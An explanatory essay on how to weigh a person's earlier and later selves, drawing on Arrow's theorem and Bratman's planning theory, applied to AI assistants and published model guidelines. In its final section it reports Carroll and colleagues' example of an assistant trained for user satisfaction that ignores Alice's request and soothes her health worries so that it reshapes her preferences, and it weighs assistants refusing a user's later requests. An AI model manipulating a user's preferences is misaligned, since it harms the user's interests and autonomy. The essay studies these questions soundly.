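Another approach is to pay people to be honest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that can get people to report their opinions truthfully when nobody can immediately check them. These schemes generally compare one person's answers with other people's, but nobody else can report what Ann will want at 60. Ann could check her own prediction when she reaches 60, but if she had lied, any fine would fall on her 60-year-old self, whom the lie had already harmed.

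*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) comes closest to the case of a single user. It models a user whose rational "system 2" decides whether to engage with each item an algorithm recommends, and whose impulsive "system 1" determines for how long. The algorithm is designed to maximize the time spent. Suppose a tempting video holds someone for 30 minutes on average and a more rewarding one for 10. If the person always accepts the rewarding video, they have to refuse the tempting one more than two-thirds of the time before recommending the rewarding one produces more viewing time.

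By refusing a tempting video, a person may miss out on a little enjoyment. Shirali proves that users can steer the algorithm only if they look far enough ahead, and otherwise it steers them. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can greatly reduce how far ahead they need to look. In this model, acting strategically helps the algorithm learn what the user really wants, so an assistant shouldn't treat all strategic behavior as deception.

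But Shirali assumes that a user's interests stay fixed within a session. Someone who wants calm music at work and a favorite singer in the evening counts as two types of user, and the model doesn't address how to weigh one against the other. The model therefore covers only conflict within a person at one time. None of this work covers a user who reports on behalf of their earlier and later selves.

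### Records, forecasts and limits

An assistant could keep dated records of what its user wanted instead of relying on their memory. Suppose the selves have the same ideals as before, but the person makes the decision at 60, when they want to work 25 hours. Without records, they could claim to have wanted 25 hours at 50 as well, and the median would fall from 40 to 25. If records show that they wanted 55, 50 and 40 hours at the three earlier ages, the median can't fall below 40, whatever they say they want now or will want at 70. A person deciding at 30 has no records of their later selves, so this remedy doesn't help against false predictions.

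Records can also mislead. A wish that someone typed when they were exhausted may not represent that whole stage of their life, so the assistant would need entries from different days and moods. It would then hold decades of intimate information that a hacker or a hostile spouse might obtain, perhaps including a lost faith or doubts about a marriage. Allowing deletion would let the user remove the wishes that count against them, but preventing it would take away their control over some of their most private information and might hold them to opinions they abandoned long ago.

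The assistant could base its forecasts for future selves on other people's lives. If it knew what people who resembled the user at 30 went on to want, it could correct for lies and projection bias. Some of these forecasts could be quite rough without changing the result. In the example, the median stays at 40 hours as long as the forecasts for ages 60 and 70 are below that. The forecast for age 50 has to be more accurate, because if it is five hours too high, so is the result.

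To forecast what a user will want at 60, the assistant would need personal data about many other people, and the user could still distort the forecast by misdescribing themselves. Some of the 60-year-olds in the data may have wanted shorter hours only because they were ill. And a user who says they will still want to work 50 hours at 60 may be lying, mistaken or unusual. If the assistant follows the forecast anyway, it overrules unusual users who are right about themselves. It might also make the forecast come true by steering them toward the life it expects them to want.

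The third remedy is to limit the present self's influence. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that random dictatorship, which picks one voter by lottery and follows their preferences, is strategy-proof. With five equally likely selves, the 30-year-old would get 55 hours one time in five. But they could guarantee 55 hours by claiming that every later self wants the same, so any limit has to cover what they say about other selves as well as about themselves.

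Partly discounting a user's predictions may just encourage bigger lies. Suppose the assistant averages the user's prediction for age 60 with an outside forecast of 25 hours. A false prediction of 50 hours then becomes 37.5 and doesn't change the median. But a false prediction of 75 becomes 50, which raises the median to 50. Ignoring the user's predictions completely would prevent this, but the assistant would lose information that only they have, such as a family illness or a private plan.

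Such limits also restrict a competent adult's control over their own life, partly on the suspicion that they might be lying or mistaken. Krügel and Uhl warn that outsiders can rarely tell why someone's preferences changed. Economists tend to side with the earlier preference if they attribute the change to temptation, and with the later one if they attribute it to new circumstances. An adviser who can choose the explanation can therefore justify almost any intervention. The user may also be able to avoid the limits, since Fernando can fill in the pension form without an assistant.

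## Governing oneself by plans instead of votes

The present self can misreport other selves' wishes only because it has to vote on their behalf. Some philosophers think no vote is needed. On their view, a person is one agent who acts at different times and makes decisions that cover many of those times. Someone who decides at 25 to become a surgeon is making one decision that they are still carrying out at 40, rather than casting the first of several votes.

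### What plans do

In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) argues that almost everything people do intentionally is part of a longer activity they have already partly planned. Unlike a desire, an intention settles a question about what to do. Someone who knows they can't spend August in both Rome and Oslo can still want both, but they can't sensibly intend both.

*Rational Planning Agency* defends norms of consistency, means-end coherence and stability for plans. For the future surgeon, consistency rules out a plan to spend those years at sea. Coherence requires applying to medical school at some point, and stability means not reconsidering the plan whenever an exam goes badly. Plans also have levels, so a law student who switches from criminal law to tort law changes a lower-level plan but keeps the plan of getting a law degree.

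Some policies concern what to count as a reason. Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, suggests that to value something is, in the basic case, to have a policy of treating it as a justification when deciding what to do. So a strong desire can count for little because the person has a policy of giving it little weight. In the voting model, such a policy would be part of one self's ranking and would not bind the other selves.

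On Bratman's account, people govern themselves at a given time if they act from a coherent standpoint made up of such plans and policies. To govern themselves over time, they must do this at each stage, and their intentions at different stages must also fit together. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens safely. Bratman counts this as successful self-management but not self-governance, because the ropes stop Ulysses from governing himself while the Sirens sing.

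Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and fighting for the Free French. If he can't compare the values at stake, he might decide to stay and later decide to fight. Each choice fits something he values, but Bratman thinks that shuffling between them makes him less self-governing over time. Shuffling can also leave a person worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* discusses John Broome's version of the story of Abraham, who can't compare obeying God with saving his son Isaac. Abraham sets out to sacrifice Isaac and then turns back, which is worse than never leaving home because he has already damaged his son's trust. A vote couldn't help either man, because his selves don't disagree and none of them has the complete ordering that the voting model requires.

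Bratman borrows one idea from groups. When people act together, each intends the joint activity to happen partly through the others' intentions, and each adjusts to the others' plans. Similarly, someone who decides in the morning how to answer questions at an evening interview expects to act through the intention they will have by then. In the evening, they fill in the details to fit what they decided earlier. Earlier intentions influence later ones but not the reverse, as with generations who build a cathedral. Bratman says that describing the person as acting "together" with themselves is a metaphor, and that there is literally only one agent.

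### Why an agent needs a future

A defender of the voting model could reply that this assumes the point in dispute, that the person who plans and the person who acts are one agent. In *Personal identity and the unity of agency*, Korsgaard (1989) argues for that unity on practical grounds, so her argument could succeed even if Parfit is right that no deep fact makes someone the same person over time.

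She begins with a single moment. If the two halves of someone's brain disagreed and each sent its own orders to the limbs, neither would get anything done. Because they share one body, they have to reach a decision. People also deliberate as if they were something over and above their desires, and to choose between those desires they need a principle they regard as their own.

Korsgaard then extends the argument over time. Careers, friendships and families last for years, and people who choose them think of themselves as the ones who will carry them on. She concludes that we usually get the explanation backwards: "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." In her view, people carrying out a plan of life have to identify with their future to be what they are now, and the idea of a merely present self has no clear content.

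This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the present self starts out with separate interests and must then decide whether to cooperate with later selves. But it doesn't remove the conflict. The 30-year-old who starts a city career identifies with a future in the city, but needn't identify with the 70-year-old who will wish they had travelled, and the dispute is about the 70-year-old's claim.

Korsgaard's own comparison is also compatible with voting. She likens a person to a state, which citizens form by adopting a way of resolving conflicts and making decisions. That explains why a person needs some procedure, but majority rule and sticking to one's plans are both procedures.

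### A second glass at dinner

Bratman's main example is someone who likes wine with dinner and wants to work afterward. Two glasses would spoil the work, so they adopt a policy of having only one. During dinner, they prefer a second glass just this once, although they know they would regret it later.

Under present-self rule, the person drinks the second glass. If the selves before, during and after dinner get one vote each, one glass wins by two to one. Averaging their utilities could reverse this. Suppose the selves before and after dinner each assign a utility of 6 to one glass and 4 to two glasses, while the self at dinner assigns 3 to one glass and 9 to two. One glass then averages 5, and two glasses average about 5.7.

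Bratman has two arguments for stopping at one glass. One is that the policy has a stronger claim to represent where the person stands than a preference about a single glass does, because the policy organizes their thinking and conduct over many dinners.

His other argument is about stability. A default of sticking with earlier decisions is useful because people have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others and with their own later choices. Normally a present preference overrides this default, since people base their plans on their preferences, and following a plan regardless would be what he calls "policy worship". But planners also identify with how they will see things later. If the diner knows they would regret the second glass and be glad to have refused it, Bratman argues, their present preference may no longer override the default.

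The philosopher Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice gives plans more authority. Resolute choosers adopt the plan that would turn out best if they followed it, and then follow it even if they come to prefer something else. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, people must be able to defend the plan both when they make it and when they act on it. They can do so because planning saves resources they value at both times. For example, a diner who can stick to a policy doesn't have to pay more for half-bottles.

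Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending* that Bratman developed his view in 1999 because he was dissatisfied with both resolute and sophisticated choice. Resolute choice left people unable to change course after re-evaluating their options. Sophisticated choice couldn't explain why people should sometimes keep to an intention despite a present preference against it.

We can see how the approaches differ by changing the details of the dinner:

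| Before dinner | After dinner | Present-self rule | One vote each | Bratman's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted a one-glass policy | Would regret a second glass | Two glasses | One glass | One glass |
| Preferred one glass but decided nothing | Would regret a second glass | Two glasses | One glass | Two glasses |
| Adopted a one-glass policy | Would be glad of a second glass | Two glasses | Two glasses | Two glasses |

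In the second row, the earlier self's preference gets a vote, but the person has no plan to stick to. They can treat the regret they expect as a reason to refuse the wine, but if they have already weighed it and still prefer to drink, Bratman's argument adds nothing. It could apply if they had a wider plan, such as finishing a book that month.

Planning can also prevent a disaster that unanimous votes would bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 that passes an electric current through his body. Each week he can earn $10,000 by moving up one setting, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighboring settings, though the highest ones are agonizing. Every week he prefers to move up, yet he would rather stay at 0 than end up at 1,000. If his selves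 voted each week, they would unanimously choose to move up until he reached 1,000. On Bratman's view, he should plan where to stop and keep to that plan, because he knows that repeatedly revising it would lead to regret.

### Does deciding create a reason?

The one-glass policy seems reasonable partly because stopping at one was already a good idea. But if deciding to do something always gave people a new reason to do it, they could make a foolish act reasonable just by deciding on it, which philosophers call bootstrapping. Bratman replies that a plan creates a burden of proof for anyone who wants to change it, including the planner, but doesn't add a reason to follow it. The burden applies only if the planner has no cause to distrust how they made the plan.

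Kavka's toxin puzzle is a harder test. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. They would receive the money in the morning and keep it even if they never drank the toxin. By the afternoon, drinking it would only make them ill. If they foresee this at midnight, they may be unable to form the intention.

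*Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009) considers whether a promise to oneself could help. Such a promise seems easy to cancel, because the person who receives a promise can usually release the person who made it. The post suggests that a better reason to keep a resolution might be the future benefits of being able to trust one's later selves to carry out resolutions.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Gauthier and McClennen make a related argument that rational people follow whichever way of deliberating serves them best, even when it requires an act that is not in their interest. People who resolutely keep useful plans can get the million, so Gauthier and McClennen conclude that drinking the toxin is rational. Critics who find this conclusion absurd count it against the whole approach.

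Bratman also rejects it and uses regret to distinguish the two cases. The person who refuses a second glass will be glad afterward, while the person who drinks the toxin will wish they hadn't. He thinks this later attitude matters because a plan implicitly extends to the point where the person looks back on it. Voting gives the same answer, because once the money is safe, even the self who formed the intention would rather not drink.

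By 2017, Bratman had come to think that his earlier argument for putting a resolution above a present preference covered too few cases of willpower. He therefore added that self-governing planners care, perhaps implicitly, about governing themselves over time. If the diner cares enough about this, they can come to think at the table that refusing the wine is best, but if they care more about the wine, they will still think it best to drink.

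This avoids bootstrapping but is much closer to present-self rule, because the diner refuses the wine for the sake of something they care about at dinner. Someone who didn't care about self-governance over time would lack this reason, whatever they had planned. Philosophers who share Hedden's view that rationality concerns a person at a time can welcome this result and say that past intentions matter only indirectly, for instance because the person has already bought a nonrefundable ticket.

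Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny ask why norms of planning should matter if they only promote what Kolodny calls "psychic tidiness". Bratman answers that self-governance is worth wanting in a way that tidiness isn't. *On self-governance over time* (2021) accepts that self-governance can support norms for a person's attitudes at one time, but doubts that the argument extends to norms over time. This doubt seems reasonable, because someone who often and happily changes course may still be governing themselves.

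### Power for the planner

McClennen wanted plans to reflect a fair bargain between a person's selves at different times. Bratman objects that when the later self keeps or breaks the bargain, the earlier self no longer exists and so can't respond. Gauthier's safeguard, as Pettigrew describes it, requires people to adopt plans that they will consider best at all times, if any exist. This protects later selves but doesn't help with temptation, because no plan for the wine seems best both before dinner and during it.

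Bratman gives later selves some protection, since present evaluations usually prevail and expected regret can count against a plan. Fernando also couldn't defend his irreversible signature as a way of governing himself at 70, for the same reason that Ulysses isn't governing himself when he is held by ropes. But the planner still chooses which option becomes the default, and when the young man can't compare his options, that is reason enough for him to keep his first choice.

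The planner also has an advantage if we are quick to call later preferences temptations. Krügel and Uhl think economists who study present bias do this. Applying Bratman's view fairly requires a way to distinguish temptation from a sincere change of values. Bratman accepts that people can decisively reject their earlier plans, and quotes Sartre on an old project that collapses "in the light of a new project which rises on its ruins".

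Regret doesn't always mark this distinction. Suppose the person in the running example planned a city career at 30 and can leave it for a farm at 50. At 50 they prefer the farm, but at 70 they will prefer the city, so they can expect to regret leaving. As with the wine, the earlier and later selves agree with each other and disagree with the one in between. But it would be strange to call a love of farming that lasts for years a temptation.

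Bratman's earlier argument about policies is more helpful here. The diner wants a second glass just this once, whereas the 50-year-old may value farming as a settled policy that shapes their life as much as the city plan did. If so, the farming policy represents them as well as the city plan does. But breaking the tie by what they value now would return us to present-self rule in one of the conflicts that most needed a solution.

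Regret is also a poor guide when the choice changes the person. Someone who resolved to stay childless, but now wants to adopt, may be glad either way. Bratman's argument relies on both regret at abandoning the plan and gladness at keeping it, so it doesn't support keeping the resolution. It doesn't help Cheragh either, since she would have regrets whether or not she wrote her novel.

### Is planning a kind of vote?

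Arrow's theorem is about ways of combining two or more rankings, but it can apply even if a person is only one agent. The diner still has to weigh the wine against the work and against their concern for self-governance. If each concern gives a ranking of at least three options, and the person combines them using only those rankings, the theorem applies at a single moment, as it does to a person with several souls. Policies about how much weight each concern deserves could avoid this, but only by using information about strength, as averaging utilities does.

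We could also treat planning as a voting rule. In a simplified version of Bratman's view with two options, the person follows the plan if it matches their present preference, and otherwise lets their expected later attitude decide. This is majority rule with one vote each for the plan, the present preference and the later attitude. It differs from an ordinary vote among selves because the earlier self votes only by making a plan. The diner's earlier self preferred one glass but decided nothing, so it has no vote. The young man's first decision counts even though he preferred neither option.

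On this interpretation, two people whose selves have identical rankings can have reason to choose differently because only one of them made a resolution. Arrow's aggregation rules can't allow this, because they use only the selves' rankings. If plans count too, the combined ranking of two options can change even though no self has changed how it ranks them, which independence was supposed to prevent.

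But the theorem still applies. If we hold the plan fixed, we have an ordinary rule for turning profiles into rankings, and if that rule meets Arrow's other conditions, it has a dictator.

Plans can still settle questions that a fair rule leaves open. If all three selves in the running example have a veto, the city, the farm and travel tie, and someone who has planned a city career can use the plan to break the tie. The result won't always be a coherent ranking, though. Suppose a person has two selves, with these preferences:

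| Self | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | Farm | City | Travel |
| Older | Travel | Farm | City |

Both selves prefer the farm to the city, so the farm ranks higher even though the person planned on the city. The selves disagree about the city and travel, so the plan decides and puts the city above travel. They also disagree about the farm and travel, but the plan includes neither, so the two tie. The farm therefore ranks above the city and the city above travel, but the farm doesn't rank above travel. The person can drop the city and make a new plan, but they don't have the transitive ranking that Arrow required.

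Planning doesn't guarantee time consistency either, since that requires people to keep judging their plan best. Resolute diners stick to one glass while still judging that two would be better, so only their actions are consistent. On Bratman's later view, a concern for self-governance can also lead them to judge the plan best again. Their judgment then depends partly on what they decided earlier, as it does with Pitis's history-dependent weights.

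In principle, the procrastinator could use such a concern to play today and work from tomorrow on. But in that example, each day's values cover only the present and the future, so the procrastinator never regrets a day spent playing. To apply Bratman's argument, we would have to add an attitude toward the past.

*Guard against temptation* combines planning with the idea of several selves. It distinguishes what a time-slice judges best from what the person over time judges best, and allows the time-slice to identify with the person, much as a player can ask what the team should do. This would explain how someone can be motivated to refuse wine even though, as a time-slice, they would rather drink it. It is fairly clear what the person over time judges best about the wine, but in the choice between the city, the farm and travel, the selves disagree about every pair of options, so we would need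 either a plan or an aggregation rule to determine what the person judges best.

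## What an assistant should do when earlier and later wishes conflict

An assistant that works for one person for years will sometimes have to choose between that person's earlier plan and their later wish. Carroll and colleagues open their paper with an example. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her become healthier and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food.

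If the assistant can only order or refuse, Arrow's theorem doesn't apply and no majority cycle can occur. But the rules still give different advice:

| Rule | Recommendation | What the assistant needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Present self | Order | What Alice wants now |
| First self | Refuse | Which self counts as first, and what its instruction covered |
| One vote each | Whatever most of her selves prefer | Which selves vote, and what the absent ones want |
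| Weighted average | Whichever option has the higher average | How strong each self's preference is, on a common scale, and how much weight each self gets |
| Planning | Refuse if she would regret the order and be glad of a refusal, otherwise order | Whether she still has the policy, and how she will see the choice later |

The first-self rule supports refusal only if "first" means the self who gave the instruction. Alice presumably ate fast food before she became ill, and that earlier self never asked for a ban.

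If the voters are Alice when she set the ban, Alice now and Alice tomorrow, the first two disagree, so tomorrow's Alice has the deciding vote and the assistant has to guess what she will want. If instead each day counts as one self and only past and present selves vote, then after supporting the ban for 60 days, Alice would have to oppose it for about two months before it was outvoted.

For the average, suppose that Alice valued a refusal at 8 and an order at 2 when she set the ban, and now values a refusal at 4 and an order at 9. With equal weights, refusing averages 6 and ordering averages 5.5, so refusing wins. Ordering wins if the present self has more than about 55% of the weight, so a small error in the weights or the utilities could reverse the decision.

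Under the planning view, the right response depends on what Alice means by "disregard". She may want one exception, like Bratman's diner, or she may have given up the policy. Alice sticking to her policy is also different from the assistant enforcing it. If the assistant refuses, it restrains her as the ropes restrained Ulysses, and Bratman doesn't count such restraint as self-governance. Reminding her of the policy and leaving the choice to her would fit the planning view better.

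### Four explanations for the same request

Alice could type the same words for very different reasons.

She may have *new information*. Perhaps her doctor has discovered that the worrying test results belonged to another patient. Her earlier self wanted the ban for her health and would have dropped it on hearing the news. Even an assistant that follows the earlier self should then place the order, unless it puts the wording of her instruction above its purpose.

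She may have a *passing impulse*, perhaps because it is midnight and she is hungry. Tomorrow's self will then probably side with the self who set the ban, and refusing would win the vote by two to one. If tomorrow's self has the same utilities as the earlier one, refusing also has the higher equal average, about 6.7 to 4.3. The planning view also supports refusing if she would regret the order and be glad the assistant refused.

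She may have had a *settled change of values*, perhaps coming over the past year to care more about eating with her friends than about living a little longer. Tomorrow's self then agrees with today's, so ordering wins the vote by two to one and has the higher average, about 6.7 to 5.3. The planning view also allows ordering, since she won't regret it.

The request may instead be *noise*. Alice might be almost indifferent between a burger and a salad, and have asked for the burger only because it came first on the menu. Her values then haven't changed, so her earlier and later selves have no dispute to settle. Her original instruction could also have been noise, though that seems unlikely since she linked it to her health.

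With these numbers, the vote, the average and the planning view agree whenever we know whether the request came from an impulse or a settled change. So for a designer who accepts any of the three, much of the difficulty is finding out which it was. Present-self rule and first-self rule avoid that question, but their drawback is that they treat an impulse and a change of values alike.

The cause of a settled change also matters. In the second half of Carroll and colleagues' example, designers have trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So it ignores her first request and supports her unhealthy habits, and she ends up truly satisfied. Her final self approves, but her initial self would have found the outcome horrifying. An assistant can't treat her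 new preference as independent evidence that ordering is right if its own reassurances produced that preference.

### How often do people change their answers?

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how stable people's moral judgments are over a few days. They asked participants to imagine that two patients need a kidney and only one kidney is available. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children, and the patient's past violent crimes and drinking.

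Participants could complete up to five sessions within two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. The same six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the patients shuffled so that people wouldn't remember them. Of the 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks. The results come from the 404 of those who completed at least three sessions.

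When shown the same pair of patients repeatedly, participants departed from their own most common answer about 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. Someone who tossed a coin each time would do so about 34% to 38% of the time over six to ten repetitions, so 20% is high. Answers were most stable when seven of the eight features favored the same patient, and much less stable when the features conflicted more evenly. People who took more features into account also changed their answers more.

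Keswani and colleagues then fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The models from two sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (correlation −0.12). To see how this instability affects AI systems, they split participants at the median on both kinds of stability, which left 147 people who were stable on both measures and 153 who were unstable on both.

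Models trained to predict people's choices made more errors for the unstable group. When the researchers trained a separate neural network on each person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one. The difference was only 5 points with GPT-2, an early language model trained on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 predicted every group's choices less accurately than the separate networks did. For the unstable group, errors also increased with the number of questions since training in three of the four tests.

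We can't tell from these figures how much of the change was noise. Many of the people who gave stable answers came to rely on fewer features in later sessions. They could have been tired, in which case a model should perhaps keep to their earlier choices. Or they could have worked out what mattered to them, and then it should follow the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone, and also need to ask people for their reasons.

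For an assistant, the study suggests that one contrary answer is weak evidence of a change. Suppose 10% of a person's answers are noise, and there is a 5% chance that their view has changed since they last gave it. After one contrary answer, the chance that they have really changed is about 32%:

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

After a second contrary answer, it rises to 81%. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they wouldn't be if the assistant asked Alice twice in five minutes while she was hungry.

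But Alice's request is less likely to be noise than the answers in the study, because she mentions her earlier instruction and cancels it, while participants who contradicted themselves often wouldn't have known it. The study also covered laypeople making hypothetical choices over days, so we can't use it to estimate how often values change over a life. It does show that an assistant will meet contradictions even when nothing important has happened to its user.

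### Replacing preferences with norms

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the question of which of Alice's preferences the assistant should satisfy. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are too changeable and dependent on context to be the target for a general-purpose assistant. In their view, it should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which everyone with a stake in them should help negotiate. For a system with a narrow job, the standards should come from that job.

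This fits what people expect of human helpers. If an employer asked for help with a diet and later asked for food that would break it, a personal assistant would probably say, "Are you sure? You told me not to," and then order the food if the employer said yes. We might expect more resistance from the staff of a residential weight-loss clinic, because people go there partly to give up some control. So the same two requests from Alice could call for different responses from a general-purpose assistant and a dieting app.

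With norms, the assistant also doesn't have to put Alice's selves on a common scale, and she knows in advance what it will do. But the people who negotiate the norm still have to choose between present-self rule, a vote and the other options, because they must decide how much an earlier instruction counts against a later one. They can make that choice openly, for many users at once, before a conflict arises.

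Keswani and colleagues' later results support the claim that reasons matter, since their participants' choices didn't reveal why those choices changed. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think most existing approaches still concentrate on which values to target and neglect how people come to have them. They see alignment mainly as governing a system's influence on preferences as they form.

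Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, longer commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. Alice's wish for a burger belongs to the first layer and her diet to the second or third. They also cite evidence that acting on a preference can change it, since people often value an option more after choosing it. So the assistant should consider how its response will affect Alice's later wants. Ordering one burger might satisfy a craving, but ordering one every evening could end her commitment to the diet without her ever deciding to give it up.

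One proposal is that the way a person's values change should be coherent, well informed, protected from manipulation and endorsed on reflection. This would rule out soothing Alice's health worries to keep her satisfied. The proposal helps less if her values change without manipulation, because her earlier and later selves might each endorse their own values on reflection, and we would still have to choose between them. Governing how Alice's preferences form also gives the assistant, or its developer, much more power over her than deciding about one meal. Someone would have to judge which direction her values should take, and a company could easily mistake its own interests for hers.

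### The rules that developers publish

OpenAI has chosen something close to present-self rule with a safeguard in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" for resolving conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, as well as conflicts between instructions from the same source. According to the summary of an earlier version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, explicit instructions prevail over implicit ones at the same level of authority, and then later ones prevail over earlier ones.

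OpenAI revised the document on October 29, 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses a case in it that closely resembles Alice's. A user tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a lava cake. The model should check with the user before ordering, unless they ask for the cake "even though I told you not to", in which case it should order it.

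Alice explicitly cancels her earlier instruction, so under this rule she gets her fast food. Her earlier self can't prevent the order, but it can make sure she remembers the ban before she breaks it. This safeguard works well against forgetfulness and some noise, but it does little against a craving, because a hungry person can easily add a cancellation to a request.

According to thezvi, the revised document also allows the model to point out that a user may regret something, such as an angry email, but not to treat a prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. In voting terms, the present self can consider a later self's likely views without giving that later self a vote. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a similar approach to earlier wishes. When the model helps someone compare job offers, it can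 use priorities they mentioned before, such as predictable hours, if it makes those assumptions visible and lets the user correct them.

Thezvi thinks the rule on sweets is reasonable but wants users to have a firmer way to "tie yourself to the mast", at least by making an override considerably harder. The chain of command may already allow this, because developers' instructions rank above users'. Alice could use a dieting app whose developer has told the model not to order sweets. The model would then refuse her later requests in the app, although she could still delete it or call the restaurant.

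Anthropic also has a written constitution for its Claude models. Thezvi says it emphasizes character and virtue, whereas OpenAI's document sets rules of action. Anthropic's approach is closer to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' ideal of a good assistant, and seems to leave more of Alice's case to the model's judgment. But we can't infer from this whether Claude would hold Alice to her first request, and a good assistant could reasonably either comply or resist.

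Written rules also don't guarantee how a model will behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's statement that its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised document.

### What a designer still has to decide

An assistant planning Alice's meals for a month has many options, so any rule that uses only her selves' rankings must violate one of Arrow's conditions. That isn't enough to reject a rule, because every other rule of that kind also violates one. OpenAI's rule makes the present self a dictator at each date, but the model then doesn't need a common scale for comparing the selves' preferences or a forecast of what the user will want at 70.

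Carroll and colleagues see a trade-off between acting only when the benefit is unambiguous, which favors doing nothing, and making difficult judgments about which influence is acceptable. Under their veto rule, an assistant would refuse Alice's order if not ordering counts as doing nothing, because the self who set the ban objects. They are still cautiously optimistic, since people often help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves. A designer could likewise aim for a response that all of Alice's selves can tolerate, even if no response is best by all their standards.

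One such response is to ask. Suppose that placing the order does Alice 6 units of harm if her request is only an impulse, refusing it does 4 units if the request is sincere and settled, and a question does 0.5 units by annoying her. If p is the probability of an impulse, the expected harm is 6p from ordering and 4(1 − p) from refusing. If her answer always reveals the truth, asking does the least expected harm when p is between about 8% and 88%.

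Her answer often won't reveal the truth, though. Asking for a reason helps if she has new information, and asking again on another day helps detect noise. But asking won't help much with a craving, since she may sincerely insist at midnight that she has changed. To avoid a refusal, she could also misreport what she will want tomorrow.

The wording of the assistant's question also matters. Kanwal and Tran point to experiments in which people favored a medical treatment when they heard how many patients survive rather than how many die, although the odds were the same. Alice could similarly give different answers to "Do you want to give up on your health?" and "Shall I get your usual fries?" A fairer question would mention both requests in her own words.

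It may be best for the assistant to ask Alice, when she sets the ban, how long it should last, which foods it should cover and how she can cancel it. For example, she could require a day's notice to cancel. If her cravings last an hour, they will all pass before the ban lifts. If her values have really changed and she lives another 30 years, she waits one day out of about 11,000. A short delay therefore filters out impulses while barely holding up settled changes, and the assistant doesn't have to judge which is which.

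This works because Alice can revoke the commitment. A ban she could never cancel would be first-self rule, and the earlier self isn't always the wiser one. If Alice set the ban while she had an eating disorder, a firm refusal could harm her recovery. She would need a way to cancel at once, and a designer might reasonably bar a general-purpose assistant from enforcing some commitments, even at the user's request. The assistant should be even more careful with a choice like Fernando's, because he can't take back his signature, while Alice can return to her diet the next day.

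The remaining question is who may set the rule. Letting Alice choose it respects her authority over her own life, but her selves may disagree about the rule just as they do about the food. Requiring the same notice to tighten a ban as to loosen it would at least stop one self from impulsively making itself harder to overrule. At present, developers set the outer limits. Carroll and colleagues warn that developers work under economic pressures that often conflict with users' well-being. For instance, a delivery company that earns a commission on every meal has a reason to favor the latest request. OpenAI states that it intends to optimize its models' responses for users' benefit and not for revenue, but Alice can't easily check this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose negotiating the standards with everyone affected, which would give Alice some say in them, but only her present self could take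 part.
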